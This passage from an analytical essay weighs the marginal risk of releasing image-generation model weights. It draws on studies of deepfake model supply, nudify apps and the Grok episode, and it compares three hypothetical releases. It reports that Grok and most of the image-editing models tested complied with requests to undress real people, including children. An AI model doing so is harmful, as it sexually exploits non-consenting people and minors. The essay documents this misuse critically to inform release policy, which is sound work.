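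These sums are small for a laboratory and within reach of a determined hobbyist, so the claim that training is affordable holds for the CIFAR-10 model. But this is the weaker of the two reasons, because someone who cannot set up a training run gains a good deal from a finished file, even if an expert could reproduce it cheaply. The CIFAR-10 model is redundant because Karras and colleagues had already posted a finished one with a better FID (1.79 against R3GAN's 1.96).

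Making a deepfake by training a model from scratch also takes far more computing time than adapting an existing one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites tutorials for adapting a large open-weight model to a particular person with about 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and as little as 15 minutes. That is about one three-thousandth of the card time R3GAN needed to learn to generate images of subjects such as trucks and frogs.

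### Which tools people misuse

To estimate how many such adapted models were in circulation, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute used CivitAI's search interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Models with this tag almost always produced photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. The people depicted ranged from film stars to an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, but one account had uploaded 975.

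The team selected 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from CivitAI and Hugging Face and labelled them by hand. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of those 2,080, 96% depicted women. The team generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so the study measures the supply of deepfake models and not the number of images people made with them, which could be thousands per download or none.

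Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, although Stable Diffusion had already been free for two years. The timing suggests that a better model can pose a marginal risk, adding to the harm even when a capable model is already available, though it does not prove that Flux caused the increase.

Two years after that jump, people no longer needed to download anything. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face Spaces, free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser. In June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person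 and a single request to undress her, and seven complied.

The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of all the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten overall, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable public figures.

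Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictured people were real. They did not record accounts, so they do not know how many users sent the requests, and someone who reworded a failed request would count more than once. In an August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics, the organisation behind the study, reported a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images, so Hugging Face could screen for them.

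The largest documented episode involved a commercial service that people could use without downloading model weights. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that in late December 2025 users of X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that Grok posted them over nine days.

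The Center's own estimate covered men and children too. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that about 23,000 of these showed children. It also reports that X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of children. "At least" is too firm, because the figure corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample and could be somewhat too high or too low.

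Other evidence also points to tools that work from a photograph of the victim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps in about four months, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). In *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Shultz audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. That is one woman in 14 and about one man in 500. Shultz also found web pages that put a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside links to nudify apps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight diffusion models are the most common tools for generating child sexual abuse material.

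None of the misuse documented in these investigations involved a model trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet at 64×64. This is only weak evidence that such models aren't misused, because nobody was looking for them. Hawkins and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion and Flux by name for detailed analysis, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined popular Spaces, and the Grok counts covered one product. All of them studied pictures of people, mostly sexual ones, so they would have missed a small face generator used to make profile pictures for fake accounts.

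A better reason to expect little misuse of small class-conditional models is that they lack what the tools in these investigations offer an abuser. Those tools start from a victim's photograph or have already learned the victim's appearance, and many need no technical skill, whereas a small class-conditional model might only draw one of ten kinds of object.

### Objections to pointing at other people's models

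If every laboratory can excuse its release by pointing to someone else's stronger model, perhaps nobody will add safeguards. The laboratory with the strongest model should not be able to use this excuse, but in practice several models may be about equally good, and then each laboratory can point to the others.

Suppose that models A and B are equally useful to abusers, who would make 100 pictures if they had either model or both, and none if they had neither. If H is the number of pictures, then

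H(A and B) − H(B alone) = 100 − 100 = 0

H(A and B) − H(A alone) = 100 − 100 = 0

H(A and B) − H(neither) = 100 − 0 = 100

Each release has a marginal risk of zero, yet the two together account for all the harm. Both laboratories can answer the NeurIPS form truthfully, but their answers are useless for deciding whether models of this kind should have safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can reveal such coordination problems but cannot solve them.

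A laboratory can guard against this by asking what would change if every comparable model disappeared at once. Losing all the ten-class CIFAR-10 generators would not affect the people who used Grok, Flux and nudify apps, so the low-resolution argument holds for those generators even under this stricter test. But many abusers would lose their main tool if all the open-weight text-to-image models disappeared. Some would move to online services, which can at least block requests and close accounts.

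Another objection is that the available tools change over time. When the first face-swapping programs appeared, a 64×64 face was close to the best that an amateur could produce automatically, and someone who dismissed those programs as low-resolution would have been wrong about their marginal risk. The same programs released in December 2026 would add very little, because newer tools need only one photograph and no training. An answer based on marginal risk therefore applies only to a particular date, and authors should say which existing models they are comparing theirs with.

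The set of available tools can also shrink. X restricted Grok's editing feature within weeks, and Shultz notes that several large deepfake repositories have closed or been seized. A model that added nothing while those services were open might become useful once they were gone. Its makers could not withdraw it by then because, as Casper and colleagues stress, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies of released weights. For the same reason, though, copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux will also remain in circulation, so the stock of tools that people can run privately rarely shrinks.

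Small models might still give people an ability they lacked. They run on weak computers, and someone who fears getting caught may prefer a mediocre program on their own computer to an excellent online service that keeps records. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, studied forums whose members exchange resources for making fake intimate images. Technically skilled members gather on sites such as 4chan, and less skilled ones on sites such as Reddit. One expert in such a network could turn a rough research model into something that hundreds of others can use.

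A small file is not necessarily safe. A LoRA add-on is tiny compared with the model it modifies, but it may contain exactly what an abuser wants, the likeness of one person. Because people can run small models on their own computers, it makes sense to compare a new one with the best tool they can already run there, rather than with better tools available only online. Small size can make a model available to more people, but it doesn't add to what the model can do.

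### Three releases compared

Three imaginary releases illustrate the considerations so far. In each, a different laboratory posts a model's weights for anyone to download. The first model is class-conditional and trained on CIFAR-10. The second is trained on the public FFHQ faces at 64×64. The third is a text-conditioned 64×64 model meant as the first stage of a cascade.

| | CIFAR-10 classes, 32×32 | Faces, 64×64 | Text-conditioned, 64×64 |
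|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Animals and vehicles | Invented people | Anything in its training pictures, perhaps including named people |
| Control | One of ten categories | Very little without extra software | A written description |
| Enlargement | Easy but pointless | Easy, with no real likeness to preserve | Easy with public enlargers |
| Existing substitutes | Equivalent models | Equivalent and much larger face models | Larger open-weight models |
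| Marginal risk | Close to zero | Small | Depends on what it does better |

The CIFAR-10 model would be nearly harmless even if it were the only image generator, so its makers hardly need to argue that people already have other generators. They can release it under an ordinary licence and justify their answer about safeguards by noting that the model covers ten categories and was trained on a public dataset.

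The face model is more useful to a wrongdoer. An invented face doesn't have to resemble a real person, so any plausible enlargement will do for a fake profile. The case for releasing this model without strong safeguards therefore depends on the many substitutes already available, such as StyleGAN and the face model that Karras and colleagues posted, which are better ways to get fake profile pictures in large numbers.

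That conclusion would change if the laboratory had trained on private photographs, because the model might then reproduce a portrait that no other generator contains. It would also change if the laboratory added a convenient way to insert a chosen person's face. In either case, the laboratory could not cite existing face models as substitutes, because they would lack the feature that made the new one dangerous.

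The text-conditioned model needs the most caution, because users can ask for any person whose appearance it has learned. Its makers could still argue that it adds little if it is worse than Stable Diffusion and Flux at everything an abuser cares about. They would have to compare how well the models depict named people, how they respond to sexual prompts, and how easily others can fine-tune them. Showing that Stable Diffusion and Flux have a lower FID or produce larger images would not be enough.

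Even a favourable result would leave the problem of models A and B, because the laboratory would be adding another general-purpose tool to those people already misuse. If the new model were better than its rivals in some respect, a surge of deepfake models could follow its release, as happened with Flux. The laboratory could begin with staged access, which Casper and colleagues recommend studying further, by letting a limited group use the model through a server while it watches for unexpected uses. It could still change its plans at that stage, but not after posting the weights.
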